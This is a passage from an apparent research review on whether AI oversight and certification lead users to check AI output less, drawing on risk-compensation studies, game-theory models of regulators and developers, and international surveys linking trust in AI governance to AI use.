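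One reason for the disagreement is that cautious and reckless people buy different cars. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006), Mannering, Maheshri and Winston used data on individual drivers and found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes, but that the devices did not significantly reduce collisions or injuries. They infer that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. Without data on individuals, a low accident rate among owners of safer cars could have looked like proof that the devices worked.

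A device can also look dangerous because of who chooses it. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) matched all of Israel's speeding tickets for 2018 to car models. Models with systems that warn of danger, for example when the car drifts out of its lane, had roughly 11–14% more speeding tickets than comparable models without them. The link held only for models whose drivers were prone to breaking rules, judged by parking tickets. The warnings may have encouraged such drivers to speed, or fast drivers may have bought cars that happened to have them. The paper cites two airbag studies that split between the same two explanations. One found that drivers with airbags became more aggressive, and the other attributed the difference to the kind of driver who chose airbags.

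Research on face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic is also unsettled. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data and found that Americans spent 11–24 fewer minutes at home after mask mandates. But *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024), a review of 47 papers, found no consistent evidence either way. People stood closer to someone in a mask in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, whereas in five of six field experiments they stood no closer or kept further away. Laboratory findings about AI certificates could likewise fail to hold in real life.

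One of those laboratory experiments also measured how far apart people stood when masks weren't an issue. Participants kept that usual distance from people with masks and stood farther from people without them, so the apparent compensation was really wariness of unmasked people. Similarly, people who check a certified AI system less than an uncertified one may have become complacent about the first or wary of the second. Only a comparison with a time or place that has no certificates can distinguish the two explanations.

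A stronger theory, risk homeostasis, holds that people have a preferred level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. If that were true of AI, no amount of auditing would reduce the risk users feel they are taking. The mask study *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes this theory from risk compensation and finds that compensation was at best partial. Most of the car research suggests the same.

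Even so, AI may be a case where compensation is stronger than usual. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 review by Hedlund, which concluded that compensation depends on whether people can see the safety measure, think it works, have a motive to change their behaviour, and control the situation. A certificate is meant to be seen and to convince people that the system is safer. Checking is tedious, which gives users a motive to skip it, and they decide for themselves whether to do it. A user who trusts a chatbot can stop checking altogether, while a driver who feels safer still has to steer. A certificate also does nothing to catch the errors that a careless user misses, whereas airbags still protect careless drivers in a crash.

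### When different people use AI

Lawyers and economists distinguish activity levels, such as how many miles a person drives, from care levels, meaning the precautions she takes while driving. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the distinction to insurance for AI companies. In these terms, a selection effect changes activity levels but not care levels.

Imagine 50 careful people, who always check AI output, and 50 casual people, who never do. At first 20 careful and 40 casual people use AI, so 67% of users don't check. If oversight raises the numbers to 40 careful and 45 casual users, that share falls to 53%. If it attracts only casual people, raising their number to 50, the share rises to 71%. Harm can increase even when the share falls. In the 53% case, the number of people who don't check still rises from 40 to 45, so more errors will go unnoticed unless the systems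 have improved.

Theory doesn't settle whether visible oversight would attract mostly careful or casual users. Careful people may be careful because they have more to lose, in which case they tolerate less risk and distrust keeps them from using AI. The safety-conscious drivers who bought airbags fit this account. But people who are good at checking a system's output can use it without trusting it, so they need less reassurance. A certificate might matter more to casual users, who have only trust to rely on. Sellers also choose whether to seek certification, and if the operators of the least reliable websites are the most eager to buy a seal, certified sites may be less reliable than uncertified ones.

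The mix of users can also change the product. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models companies that buy answers from AI developers, check them and resell them. Customers who receive a false answer leave, which gives companies a reason to check. Companies check more and charge more when more of their customers would lose a lot from a false answer, as in law or medicine. In the paper's numerical example, once such customers make up about a quarter of the market, it also becomes profitable to switch to a more expensive model with a lower error rate. Oversight could therefore improve AI for casual users if it brought in careful, high-stakes users, but could make it worse if it brought in only casual ones. This depends on customers noticing false answers, which casual users often won't do.

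### Games between users, developers and regulators

The analysis so far has taken the quality of oversight as given, but in practice regulators and developers respond to what users do. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, study this with evolutionary game theory, which assumes that people copy whoever in their group is doing better, not that they are perfectly rational. Users decide whether to use AI, developers whether to pay extra to make it safe, and regulators whether to pay to enforce the rules. Regulators receive funding only if people use AI.

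In the basic version of the model, regulators have no incentive to enforce the rules. Enforcement costs them money, and their funding is the same either way because users can't tell a diligent regulator from a lazy one. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers stop paying for safety, however large the fines are on paper. If unsafe AI still does users more good than harm, everyone uses it; otherwise nobody does. Widespread use is therefore not evidence that people think the rules work.

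Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. The first rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers. This can produce a cycle, because once all developers behave, regulators have nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe AI returns. The second is conditional trust, where users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation, so a regulator that doesn't enforce the rules loses its funding. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, enforcing is worthwhile for regulators as long as more than one user in eight adopts AI, even if every developer complies. Safe AI, real enforcement and wide use can then support each other. But if enforcement costs 5, more than the funding, conditional trust is not enough. It can even reduce adoption, because users wait for an approval that regulators can't afford to give.

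Conditional trust requires users to know which regulators do their job, and the first model assumes that they know this. A follow-up, *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), adds commentators who investigate developers or regulators and inform the public. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models play the roles of users, developers and regulators. Incentives worked when users trusted fully, but conditional trust could make cooperation worse. The results may depend on the language model used, so they are weak evidence about human behaviour, but they show that the benefit of conditional trust depends on how the players make decisions.

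All these models treat trust as a decision to use AI. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, object that trust is a reason for using AI, not the use itself. They define trust as checking less often, which fits the question of vigilance better. In their model, users and developers interact for ten rounds. Some users always adopt AI without checking, and some never adopt it. A third group checks every round and leaves if the system is unsafe. A fourth checks every round at first, then only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds.

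When the penalty for unsafe AI was only a fifth of the cost of safety, developers still made safe products as long as the cost of checking was low. When a check cost an eighth of the benefit from a safe system, behaviour cycled. Users stopped checking once they saw that developers were making safe products, developers began to cut corners on safety, and users went back to checking. When a check cost a quarter of the benefit, users stopped checking, developers exploited this, and users then stopped using AI.

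In this model, users who check an AI product also benefit other users, because checking gives developers a reason to keep the product safe for everyone. If visible oversight persuades users to stop checking, it removes that pressure and must replace it. A certificate is not enough unless it is backed by a penalty larger than the cost of safety. With such a penalty, the outcome in which developers build safe AI and users never check is stable.

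Distrust can also sustain itself. If unsafe AI does users more harm than good, a situation where nobody uses AI and nobody makes it safe is stable even with high penalties, because a developer without customers gains nothing from paying for safety. Bashir and colleagues chose illustrative payoffs and treated all users as alike, so their results show which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are.

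### Observations that would separate the three answers

A fall in relative self-reliance does not by itself show overtrust, because it also happens when a user rightly stops checking a system that now fails only 2% of the time. A user overtrusts the system only if their checking falls further than the true failure rate justifies. The numbers from the examples above show how the three answers differ.

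| | Checking by existing users | Their expected cost per task | Who uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance improves | Falls only if the system is now good enough | Falls, for example from 5 to 2 | May stay the same |
| Overtrust | Falls although the system still needs checking | Rises, for example from 5 to 8 | May stay the same |
| Selection effect | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the system itself changes | Changes |

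To fill in the table, a researcher would have to vary the certificate and the system's true failure rate separately. If people stop checking a certified system that still fails 8% of the time, they trust it too much. But this would not prove that certificates cause overtrust outside the laboratory, because if most real certificates go to systems that fail 2% of the time, checking less would usually serve people well. An experiment can show how people respond to a certificate, but judging that response also requires data on how often certified systems fail.

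To detect selection, the researcher could assign some people to use AI and let others choose. In the example with 100 people, 50% of those assigned to use AI would skip the checks with or without a certificate. Among those who chose to use it, the share would go from 67% without a certificate to 53% or 71% with one. The researcher could then compare the two groups to see how much of the change came from new users.

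Experiments also need to vary the stakes. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because AI handled it badly. Consultants with AI finished faster than those without it, and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much. But a mistake in an experiment has few consequences for participants, so people who knew exactly how unreliable the AI was might also have skipped checking its answers. Raising the stakes, or telling participants the error rate, would separate these explanations.

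Researchers can test the participation threshold without any certificate by comparing what trusting and distrustful people use AI for. If distrustful people hold back because they fear the AI will fail, the two groups should be about equally likely to ask a chatbot for a recipe, but distrustful people should be less likely to use one for important tasks that are hard to check. If they avoid AI even for recipes, they probably have another reason, such as disapproval of the companies that make it.

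## Surveys of countries and populations: distrust and use side by side

Americans have become more likely to use AI and more doubtful that the government can regulate it effectively. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67% over the same period. The share who doubted that companies would develop and use AI responsibly stayed at 59%.

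AI has spread despite distrust, but distrust may still have slowed it. Chatbots improved quickly in those two years, which would have attracted more users anyway and could have hidden a slowdown. The participation model predicts that any slowing effect of distrust on the use of free chatbots would be small.

In 2024, under President Biden, 54% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans doubted the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 74% and 61%, so people's answers seem to depend partly on who is in power. This shift could support a sharper test of whether distrust holds people back. If it does, chatbot use should have grown more slowly among Democrats than among Republicans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI from a Stanford University institute, compares the parties at only one point, in 2025, when Democrats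 were slightly more likely to interact with AI every day. A strong effect of distrust would not produce that pattern, but Democrats are also more likely to be graduates, which could hide such an effect, and data from one point can't show growth.

AI use also rose elsewhere without any gain in public confidence. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, reports an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, run between November 2024 and January 2025. The university's researchers had asked many of the same questions in 17 of those countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Between the two surveys, the share of employees in those 17 countries who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. The share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. The average rating of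 whether existing laws made AI safe did not change. The two surveys used separate samples, and the trust questions compared here were about AI in general, in healthcare and in hiring, not about chatbots.

### Countries that trust their regulators

Comparisons between countries seem to give more support to the idea that distrust holds AI back. Stanford HAI reports a 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos, in which an average of 54% said they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was lowest in the United States (31%) and highest in Singapore (81%). In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 53% of Americans and 73% of Singaporeans used AI at least every few months. Across the 26 countries in both surveys, the correlation between trust in government to regulate AI and use of AI is 0.66.

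Much of that correlation comes from the difference between richer and poorer countries. People in India, Mexico and Colombia report both high trust in their regulators and high use of AI, while people in most rich countries report less of both. Among the 16 advanced economies, the correlation depends heavily on Singapore. Without Singapore it falls to 0.40, which could easily be chance in a group of 15. Countries with equal trust can also differ widely in use. In Brazil, Turkey and the Netherlands, 48% of people trusted their government to regulate AI, but 82% of Brazilians, 81% of Turks and 43% of the Dutch used AI.

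The figures for use are doubtful. In the Melbourne survey, 80% of people in emerging economies and 58% in advanced ones used AI regularly. But Stanford HAI points out that in data on whole populations, AI adoption rises strongly with income per person. The results probably conflict because the Melbourne researchers recruited people from online panels, whose members in emerging economies are younger, richer, more urban and better educated than their compatriots. The differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education, but those controls can't correct for income, city life or being online enough to join a panel. With better figures for use, the correlation of 0.66 could shrink a great deal.

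### Denmark and Romania

Denmark and Romania show how much the results depend on the measure used. Lucau and colleagues' country comparison draws on the Melbourne survey, Eurostat's figures on AI use and the Eurobarometer (the EU's regular opinion poll).

| | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the past three months (2025) | 48.4% | 17.8% |
| Used any AI at least every few months (online panel, 2024–25) | 57% | 62% |
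| Tend to trust the national government (2026) | 59% | 31% |
| Tend to trust the national parliament (2026) | 67% | 25% |
| Tend to trust the legal system (2026) | 90% | 45% |
| Confident in the government's use of AI (approximate) | 71% | 43% |
| Think current AI laws and safeguards are adequate | 36% | 47% |
| Trust in AI, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Danes lead Romanians by 28 to 45 percentage points on trust in their institutions and by 31 points on Eurostat's measure of AI use. Taken alone, those figures suggest that people who trust the state use more AI, but Romanians trust AI itself slightly more than Danes do and use it less. Confidence in AI governance is also mixed, since Danes think better of their government's use of AI and Romanians think better of the laws. Romanians scored higher than Danes in 2025 on generalized trust, the attitude examined in the Dutch study of shareholders,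 at 7.5 against 5.7 out of 10, but a break in the Danish series makes that comparison unreliable.

The Melbourne panel puts Romania ahead of Denmark on use partly because its question was broader than Eurostat's and included tools such as the voice assistant Siri. The panel also has too many Romanian graduates. They made up 56% of the Romanian panel, against 45% of the Danish one, and use depends far more on education in Romania. Among people aged 25 to 64, Eurostat found that 42.7% of Romanian graduates used generative AI, compared with 11.9% of those with a medium level of education and 2.6% of those with a low one. The Danish figures were 63.5%, 39.2% and 26.6%. At these rates, about 29% of the Romanians and 49% of the Danes in the panels would be users. The excess of graduates can therefore account for a large part of Romania's high figure, but Denmark would still be 20 points ahead.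 The rest of the reversal probably comes from the broader question and from other differences between people who answer online surveys and those who don't.

Eurostat's ranking is the better one because its survey represents the whole population. Lucau and colleagues think that skills and opportunities explain Denmark's lead better than trust does. In another EU survey, 89% of Danes and 56% of Romanians considered themselves skilled enough to use recent digital technology in daily life. The gap in use is also widest where an employer or school might introduce people to AI. Romanians used generative AI privately at 43% of the Danish rate, but for work or formal education at only 19%. This explanation also has a weakness, because Romanians and Danes rated their knowledge of AI equally in the Melbourne survey, and Romanians were more confident in their ability to use it.

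Even a clear ranking of countries would not show whether distrustful individuals use less AI. In a hypothetical country with good schools and fast internet, 30% of people trust the regulators, and AI use is 60% among them and 50% among the rest. In a poorer country, 60% trust the regulators, and AI use is 25% among them and 15% among the rest. In both countries, trusting people are 10 percentage points more likely to use AI. Yet overall use is 53% in the country with less trust and 21% in the country with more. Differences in skills and income between Denmark and Romania could likewise hide an effect of trust, or make one appear where none exists.

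### Italy and the United States

One way to handle such differences is to compare similar people in different countries, as *Embracing gen AI* (Loschiavo, Armantier and colleagues, 2026) does for Italy and the United States. It uses two 2024 surveys with the same questions about AI, one by the Bank of Italy and one by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Italians were less likely than Americans to have used generative AI in the previous year (31.0% against 36.4%), even though they had more trust in government agencies to keep their personal data safe when offering AI services (3.3 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale).

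But the two populations differ. A third of the Americans had a degree, compared with 16% of the Italians, and the Americans were also younger and less often retired. Loschiavo and colleagues estimated that if Italy had the American mix of ages, education, sexes and jobs, and Italians of each kind kept their own habits, use of generative AI in Italy would be 10.1 percentage points higher, at about 41%. That is about five points above the American figure. The adjusted figures favour the idea that trust encourages use, although the raw figures count against it.

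The adjusted lead is fragile, though. The Italian survey took place about six months after the American one, while use was growing fast. Among people who used AI at least weekly, population mix explained the whole 2.0-point gap, leaving no Italian lead. With only two countries, any other difference between Italians and Americans could also explain the lead.

Under the participation model, trust should matter most for serious tasks, but the Italian results don't fit this well. Italians had more trust in the institutions around AI, yet they were 6.1 points less likely than similar Americans to expect to use AI for financial advice in the next year. They were also 13.9 points more likely to think that AI would improve their finances. Loschiavo and colleagues suggest that Italians may want a human adviser between themselves and AI, or may expect AI to improve their finances by strengthening the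 economy.

### The Melbourne model of trust

The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey can also show how attitudes are related within individuals. The researchers used structural equation modelling to find out which beliefs best predict trust in AI. Because attitudes can't be observed directly, this method estimates each one from a person's answers to several questions. It then measures how strongly each attitude predicts another when the rest are held constant.

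They compared four beliefs. One is essentially confidence in AI governance. It combines the belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient with confidence in governments, technology companies, other businesses, universities and hospitals to develop and use AI in the public interest. The others are the benefits people expect from AI, how much they know about it, and how much they worry about its risks. The model's final outcome is acceptance, or how much people approve of the use of AI.

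| Belief | Link to trust in AI | Direct link to acceptance | Total link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in AI governance | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Worry about risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The numbers are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ. Among people alike on the other three beliefs, the model predicts that someone one standard deviation more confident in AI governance will have 0.62 standard deviations more trust in AI. The same difference in knowledge predicts only 0.11 more. The last column adds each belief's direct link to acceptance to its indirect link through trust, which is its link to trust multiplied by 0.43, the strength of the link between trust and acceptance. Confidence in governance still has the strongest link to acceptance, but its lead over expected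 benefits is much smaller than it is for trust.

Part of the 0.62 may arise because the questions resemble each other. Saying that technology companies will develop AI in the public interest is close to saying that AI is safe and ethical, which the researchers counted as part of trust in AI. The model explains 79% of the variation in trust, which is very high for a survey of attitudes and would be less surprising if some questions measured nearly the same thing. People may also form an overall impression of AI first and answer every question to match it.

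The model also leaves out AI use. Someone can approve of doctors using AI to read scans but never open a chatbot, or use one every day and wish it had never been invented. The report's evidence on use consists of simple correlations, which don't control for other factors. How often people use AI had a correlation of 0.48 with trust in AI and 0.40 with confidence in the organisations that develop and use it, equivalent to 23% and 16% of the variation in use. At work, the correlation between trust in AI and frequency of use was 0.46.

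A rough calculation suggests that something besides trust connects confidence in governance with use. Confidence in the organisations had a correlation of 0.54 with trust in AI, and trust had a correlation of 0.48 with use. If confidence affected use only by raising trust, its correlation with use should be about 0.54 × 0.48, or 0.26, but it was 0.40. Imperfect measurement of trust could account for some of the difference, and so could any trait that makes people both confident in the rules and likely to use AI.

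Income may explain part of the link between confidence in AI regulation and AI use. In the Melbourne survey, 69% of people with high incomes thought existing AI regulation was sufficient, compared with 28% of people with low incomes. Over 80% of people with high incomes used AI regularly, compared with less than half of those with low incomes. Suppose that 85 of 100 high-income people and 45 of 100 low-income people use AI, whatever they think of the rules. With the survey's levels of confidence, 73% of the 97 people who think the rules are sufficient would be users, compared with 57% of the other 103. Income would produce this 16-point gap even though confidence had no effect on use. Young people and people with AI training were also more likely both to use AI and to be satisfied with the rules, so age and training could produce similar gaps. Measuring how much of the link remains would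 require comparing people with the same income, age and skills.

The link may also run from use to confidence. People who had experienced or observed the benefits of AI trusted it more, and someone whose chatbot saves her an hour a day may come to think better of the company behind it and the rules that allow it. The Israelis who received shares similarly became more trusting. But trust in AI fell in the 17 countries where the researchers could compare 2022 with 2024, although more people were using it. The researchers suggest that people had learned more about its limitations. Experience may raise some users' trust and lower others', and a survey that questions each person once can't separate these effects.

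Most people's confidence in AI governance is a general impression that has little to do with actual laws. In the Melbourne survey, 83% of people did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. The EU's AI Act had entered into force a few months before the survey, but its first obligations did not apply until February 2025, after the survey had ended. People in countries covered by the Act were no more likely than people in other advanced economies to know about AI rules in their country or to think them adequate. A law that people haven't heard of can hardly change how they use AI, even if it makes the systems safer.

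### Trust in whom?

Studies of shareholders mostly measured generalized trust, which may be the wrong kind of trust for predicting how people treat AI. *Understanding Trust in AI as an Information Source* (Hazra and Serra-Garcia, 2025) measured trust in a language model's answers to policy questions among more than 2,900 people in 11 countries, and compared the results with the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of attitudes. The pattern of trust in the model closely matched that of trust in traditional sources of information, but not that of generalized trust. Trust was lower in high-income countries, especially among people with right-leaning views and those with less education. Although participants in the experiment responded to real answers from a model, their nationality and level of trust could not be assigned at random, so the study shows which attitudes go together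 but not which of them cause the others.

Trust in institutions may influence which AI people rely on more than whether they use AI at all. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China about DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and ChatGPT. People with high trust in Chinese institutions felt stronger emotional trust in DeepSeek and judged its competence more favourably relative to ChatGPT's. DeepSeek's advantage was weaker among people with low institutional trust. Huang, Jia and Pan argue that these users may see a foreign model's distance from the Chinese authorities as a sign of independence.

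If that is right, people who distrust their own regulators can switch to a foreign AI product instead of giving up AI. A Chinese investor who distrusts the local stock market has fewer easy alternatives. But everyone in the survey had used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product in the past three months, so it leaves out people who avoid AI entirely because of distrust. China also restricts access to ChatGPT, and many people get around this with software that disguises their location. The respondents, who were mostly young and often students, are probably unusual in their skills and attitude to the authorities.

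People may view AI in government offices differently. The OECD (2026) asked people in its member countries how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six good outcomes with AI. On average, 43% expected services better tailored to people's needs and 42% expected lower costs, but only 35% expected fair treatment and 32% expected agencies to protect personal information. Thirty-five percent were not confident of any of the six. People who trusted their government were more optimistic, as were those who knew more about AI and those who expected the government to regulate new technologies appropriately.

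Norway can look sceptical or trusting depending on how a survey is worded. The OECD lists it among the countries where over 40% of people have low confidence in their government's use of AI. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, at least 65% of Norwegians had confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. The Melbourne figure includes people with only moderate confidence, and the OECD asked about specific outcomes, which may bring more doubts to mind than a general question.

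The OECD data also concern AI that people often can't avoid. Someone who applies for a benefit can't choose whether an official uses an algorithm to assess her claim. Her distrust can lead her to complain or vote differently, but she can't opt out as an investor can.

Stated confidence may mean different things under different governments. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) compared the Melbourne survey's averages for 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less and thought it less trustworthy. Without controls, each extra point on the index was associated with 0.133 points less acceptance on the survey's five-point scale. With controls for income per person, age, sex, education and knowledge of AI, the difference fell to 0.046 but was still statistically significant.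 The link between democracy and trust in AI also shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to opaque decisions by officials may be less troubled by opaque decisions by machines. To reduce the risk of reverse causation, in which AI weakens democracy, they repeated the analysis with democracy scores from 2017. The result also held without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. But 47 countries are few for an analysis with 11 explanatory variables, and people in authoritarian countries may be reluctant to criticise anything their government promotes. High confidence in AI governance there could reflect sincere trust, habitual deference or caution. The paper measures only attitudes, so it can't show whether any of these leads people to use AI more.

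### Why non-users say they stay away

The most direct evidence on whether distrust stops people from using AI is the reasons non-users give. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 27% of employees never intentionally used AI at work. When asked why, with several answers allowed, 58% of them said AI was not helpful, required or used for their job, 19% preferred to work without it, 14% didn't understand how to use it, and 14% weren't allowed to. Only 12% said they didn't trust AI tools, or about 3% of all employees. Lack of trust was among the top three reasons in several rich countries, including the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands, but no more than 20% of non-users there chose it.

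These people were also talking about the tools, and only some would have had regulators or companies in mind. So distrust in AI governance probably keeps very few people from using AI at all at work. The figure could be too low, since people aren't always aware of their reasons, and someone may call AI unhelpful because she expects it to be wrong. But even if distrust was the real reason for every employee who preferred to work without AI, the total would be at most 8% of the workforce.

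Only people who never use AI at work were asked this question, so the answers leave out employees who use a chatbot to polish their emails but would not trust it with a contract. Under the participation model, distrust should affect these employees most.

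## Who uses AI anyway, and how carefully they check it

If distrust in AI governance keeps cautious people away from AI, the remaining users will check its output less than the average adult would. Testing for this selection effect requires measuring the same people's confidence in AI governance, their use of AI, and how often they check its output. Surveys usually cover one or two of these, so the answer depends on combining results from different groups.

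### How far distrust and use go together

People who use AI more often are more likely to trust the information it gives them. NORC at the University of Chicago surveyed 1,090 US adults in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In their personal lives, 21% used AI daily and 38% never used it. Half of all adults had some or a lot of trust in information from AI, including 80% of daily users, 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it.

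These figures imply that about 85% of people who trust AI's information use AI, compared with about 40% of those who don't. Still, nearly a third of users have little or no trust in what AI tells them. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, which is plausible, but its survey measured trust only once.

Concern about how people and companies handle AI is closer to distrust in governance, and it seems to deter fewer people from using AI. In December 2025, the polling company Verian surveyed a randomly recruited panel and found that 75% of British adults were concerned about irresponsible use of AI and 69% used AI tools (*Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI*, 2026). At least 44% of adults were therefore both concerned and using AI, so at least 59% of concerned adults used it.

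The consultancy EY (2026) reports a link in the opposite direction, with scepticism often highest among the most frequent AI users, particularly educated office workers. In its survey, 43% of people trusted companies to manage AI-related data effectively and 41% trusted governments to do so. This conflicts with the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, where people who used AI more had more confidence in the organisations behind it. The Melbourne result deserves more weight because it is a correlation across a very large sample, while EY's is a remark in a press release.

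Office workers could still be an exception, because many of them have to use AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, in which 44% of employed people used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone whose job requires AI does use it, about seven in ten people who use AI at work have little choice, whether or not they trust it.

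### Age, education and sex

Trust explains little of the difference in AI use between young and old. In NORC's survey, 73% of adults under 30 used AI in their personal lives, compared with 50% of those aged 60 or over, but the two groups trusted its information almost equally, at 55% and 50%. People aged 30 to 44 trusted AI's information least, at 42%, yet 65% of them used it.

Expected benefits are a more likely explanation for who uses AI. Someone who can't think of a use for a chatbot has no reason to try one, however well regulated it is. In June 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics found that 47% of people aged 16 to 29 agreed that AI would benefit them, compared with 16% of people aged 70 or over. British use falls just as steeply with age. A December 2025 YouGov survey of 1,287 UK adults found that 58% of 18- to 24-year-olds used AI frequently, compared with 19% of people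 aged 55 or over.

Education is harder to separate from trust, because both use and trust rise with it. In the American data, 78% of graduates used AI personally and 61% trusted its information, compared with 50% and 41% of people with a high-school education or less. In *The gen AI gender gap*, Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues (2024) tested whether attitudes explain such differences, using a February 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey of 890 US household heads. Being 20 years older was associated with 45% lower odds of having used generative AI in the past year, and having a degree was associated with 85% higher odds. After the researchers controlled for privacy concerns and trust, the figures were 44% and 95%. Age and education therefore predict use for reasons other than trust.

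Trust still helped predict who uses AI. A model using age, education and other personal characteristics scored 0.10 on a scale where 0 means it predicts no better than the average rate and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Adding privacy and trust raised the score to 0.18. Adding people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, instead of privacy and trust, raised it to 0.32. But people learn about AI by using it, so knowledge is partly a result of use.

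Aldasoro and colleagues mainly studied the gap in generative AI use between men, 50% of whom had used it, and women, 37% of whom had. Self-rated knowledge accounted for about three quarters of the part of the gap that attitudes and knowledge could explain. Privacy and trust accounted for roughly an eighth, and so did expected economic benefits and risks. Women trusted AI relative to humans for medical matters less than men did, averaging 2.45 on a seven-point scale against men's 3.09. But women and men had similar trust in the government to store their data safely when it used AI tools (2.90 and 2.95, a difference well within chance), so distrust of the authorities does not explain why women used AI less.

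Worry about AI's effects on society may explain some of the gender gap in AI use. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, used British government surveys of about 9,172 people from 2023 and 2024. They found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was wider among people worried about AI's effects on mental health or the environment, and it exceeded 45 percentage points among some groups of young, digitally skilled people who were very worried. Only about 17% of the sample were weekly users, so figures for such narrow groups are unreliable.

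Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's lower use may be a reasonable response to real harms, and that better safeguards would narrow the gap. They matched similar people across the two years and found that greater optimism about AI's impact went with a larger rise in use among women. The surveys questioned different people each year, so they can't show that becoming more optimistic led any woman to start using AI. If they are right, visible oversight would bring in more women than men. That would change how carefully the average user checks AI's output only if women and men check differently, which the surveys did not measure.

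### Do people who know less about AI use it more?

Knowledge of AI should affect how carefully people check it, since users who don't know that chatbots invent facts have no reason to look for invented ones. In the Federal Reserve survey, people who rated their own knowledge highly used AI more. But Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested people's knowledge instead in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, and found that those who scored lower were more open to AI.

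Of 301 people asked online, 64% expected otherwise, predicting that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI. The next table shows how much a one-standard-deviation gap in test scores mattered in each survey, calculated from the paper's coefficients.

| Participants | Outcome | Difference for higher scorers |
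|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for assignments, 1 to 5 | −0.18 |
| 401 online workers | Past use of five kinds of AI tool, 1 to 5 | −0.22 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human, five tasks, 1 to 7 | −0.46 |
| 1,000 online participants | Attitudes to AI products, 1 to 7 | −0.09 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human, 26 tasks, 1 to 7 | −0.19 |
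| 1,006 consumers, tasks that seem to need human qualities | Preference for AI over a human, 1 to 7 | −0.35 |
| 1,006 consumers (same survey), other tasks | Preference for AI over a human, 1 to 7 | +0.24 |

The effects are mostly small. Knowledge accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in attitudes in the survey of 1,000 online participants and about 10% in the survey of 1,006 US adults, where the link was strongest.

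Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries and found that people were less receptive to AI in countries with more AI specialists. But in this comparison they measured receptivity by agreement with four statements, including one about trusting companies that use AI, so the result is about attitudes rather than use. The association shrank by 40% once they controlled for human development.

They think this is because people who don't understand AI find it magical. Someone who doesn't know how a language model works may be awed that it can write a love poem, whereas someone who does know sees pattern matching. Yet less knowledgeable people rated AI as less capable and less ethical, and feared it more. The last two rows of the table support this explanation. Knowledge of AI lowered the preference for it among participants shown tasks such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and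 raised it among those shown tasks such as checking the piece's sources, where there is less to be awed by.

In the survey of 1,006 US adults, each extra correct answer went with a 0.10-point lower preference for AI, and the sense of magic accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 points of that difference. The researchers measured people's knowledge of AI but didn't teach them about it, so they can't show that learning about AI would reduce anyone's preference for it.

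Only one of the surveys asked about actual use, and a reanalysis weakens its finding. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) splits the survey's five kinds of tool into writing assistants, such as ChatGPT, and everything else, such as image generators and meditation apps. For the other tools, the predicted chance of never having used them rose from 50% among people with very low scores to 82% among those with very high scores. For writing assistants, it rose only from 27% to 35%, which could be due to chance. With the original paper's control variables, lower scorers used writing assistants more often, so Inouzhe Valdes does not conclude that there is no link.

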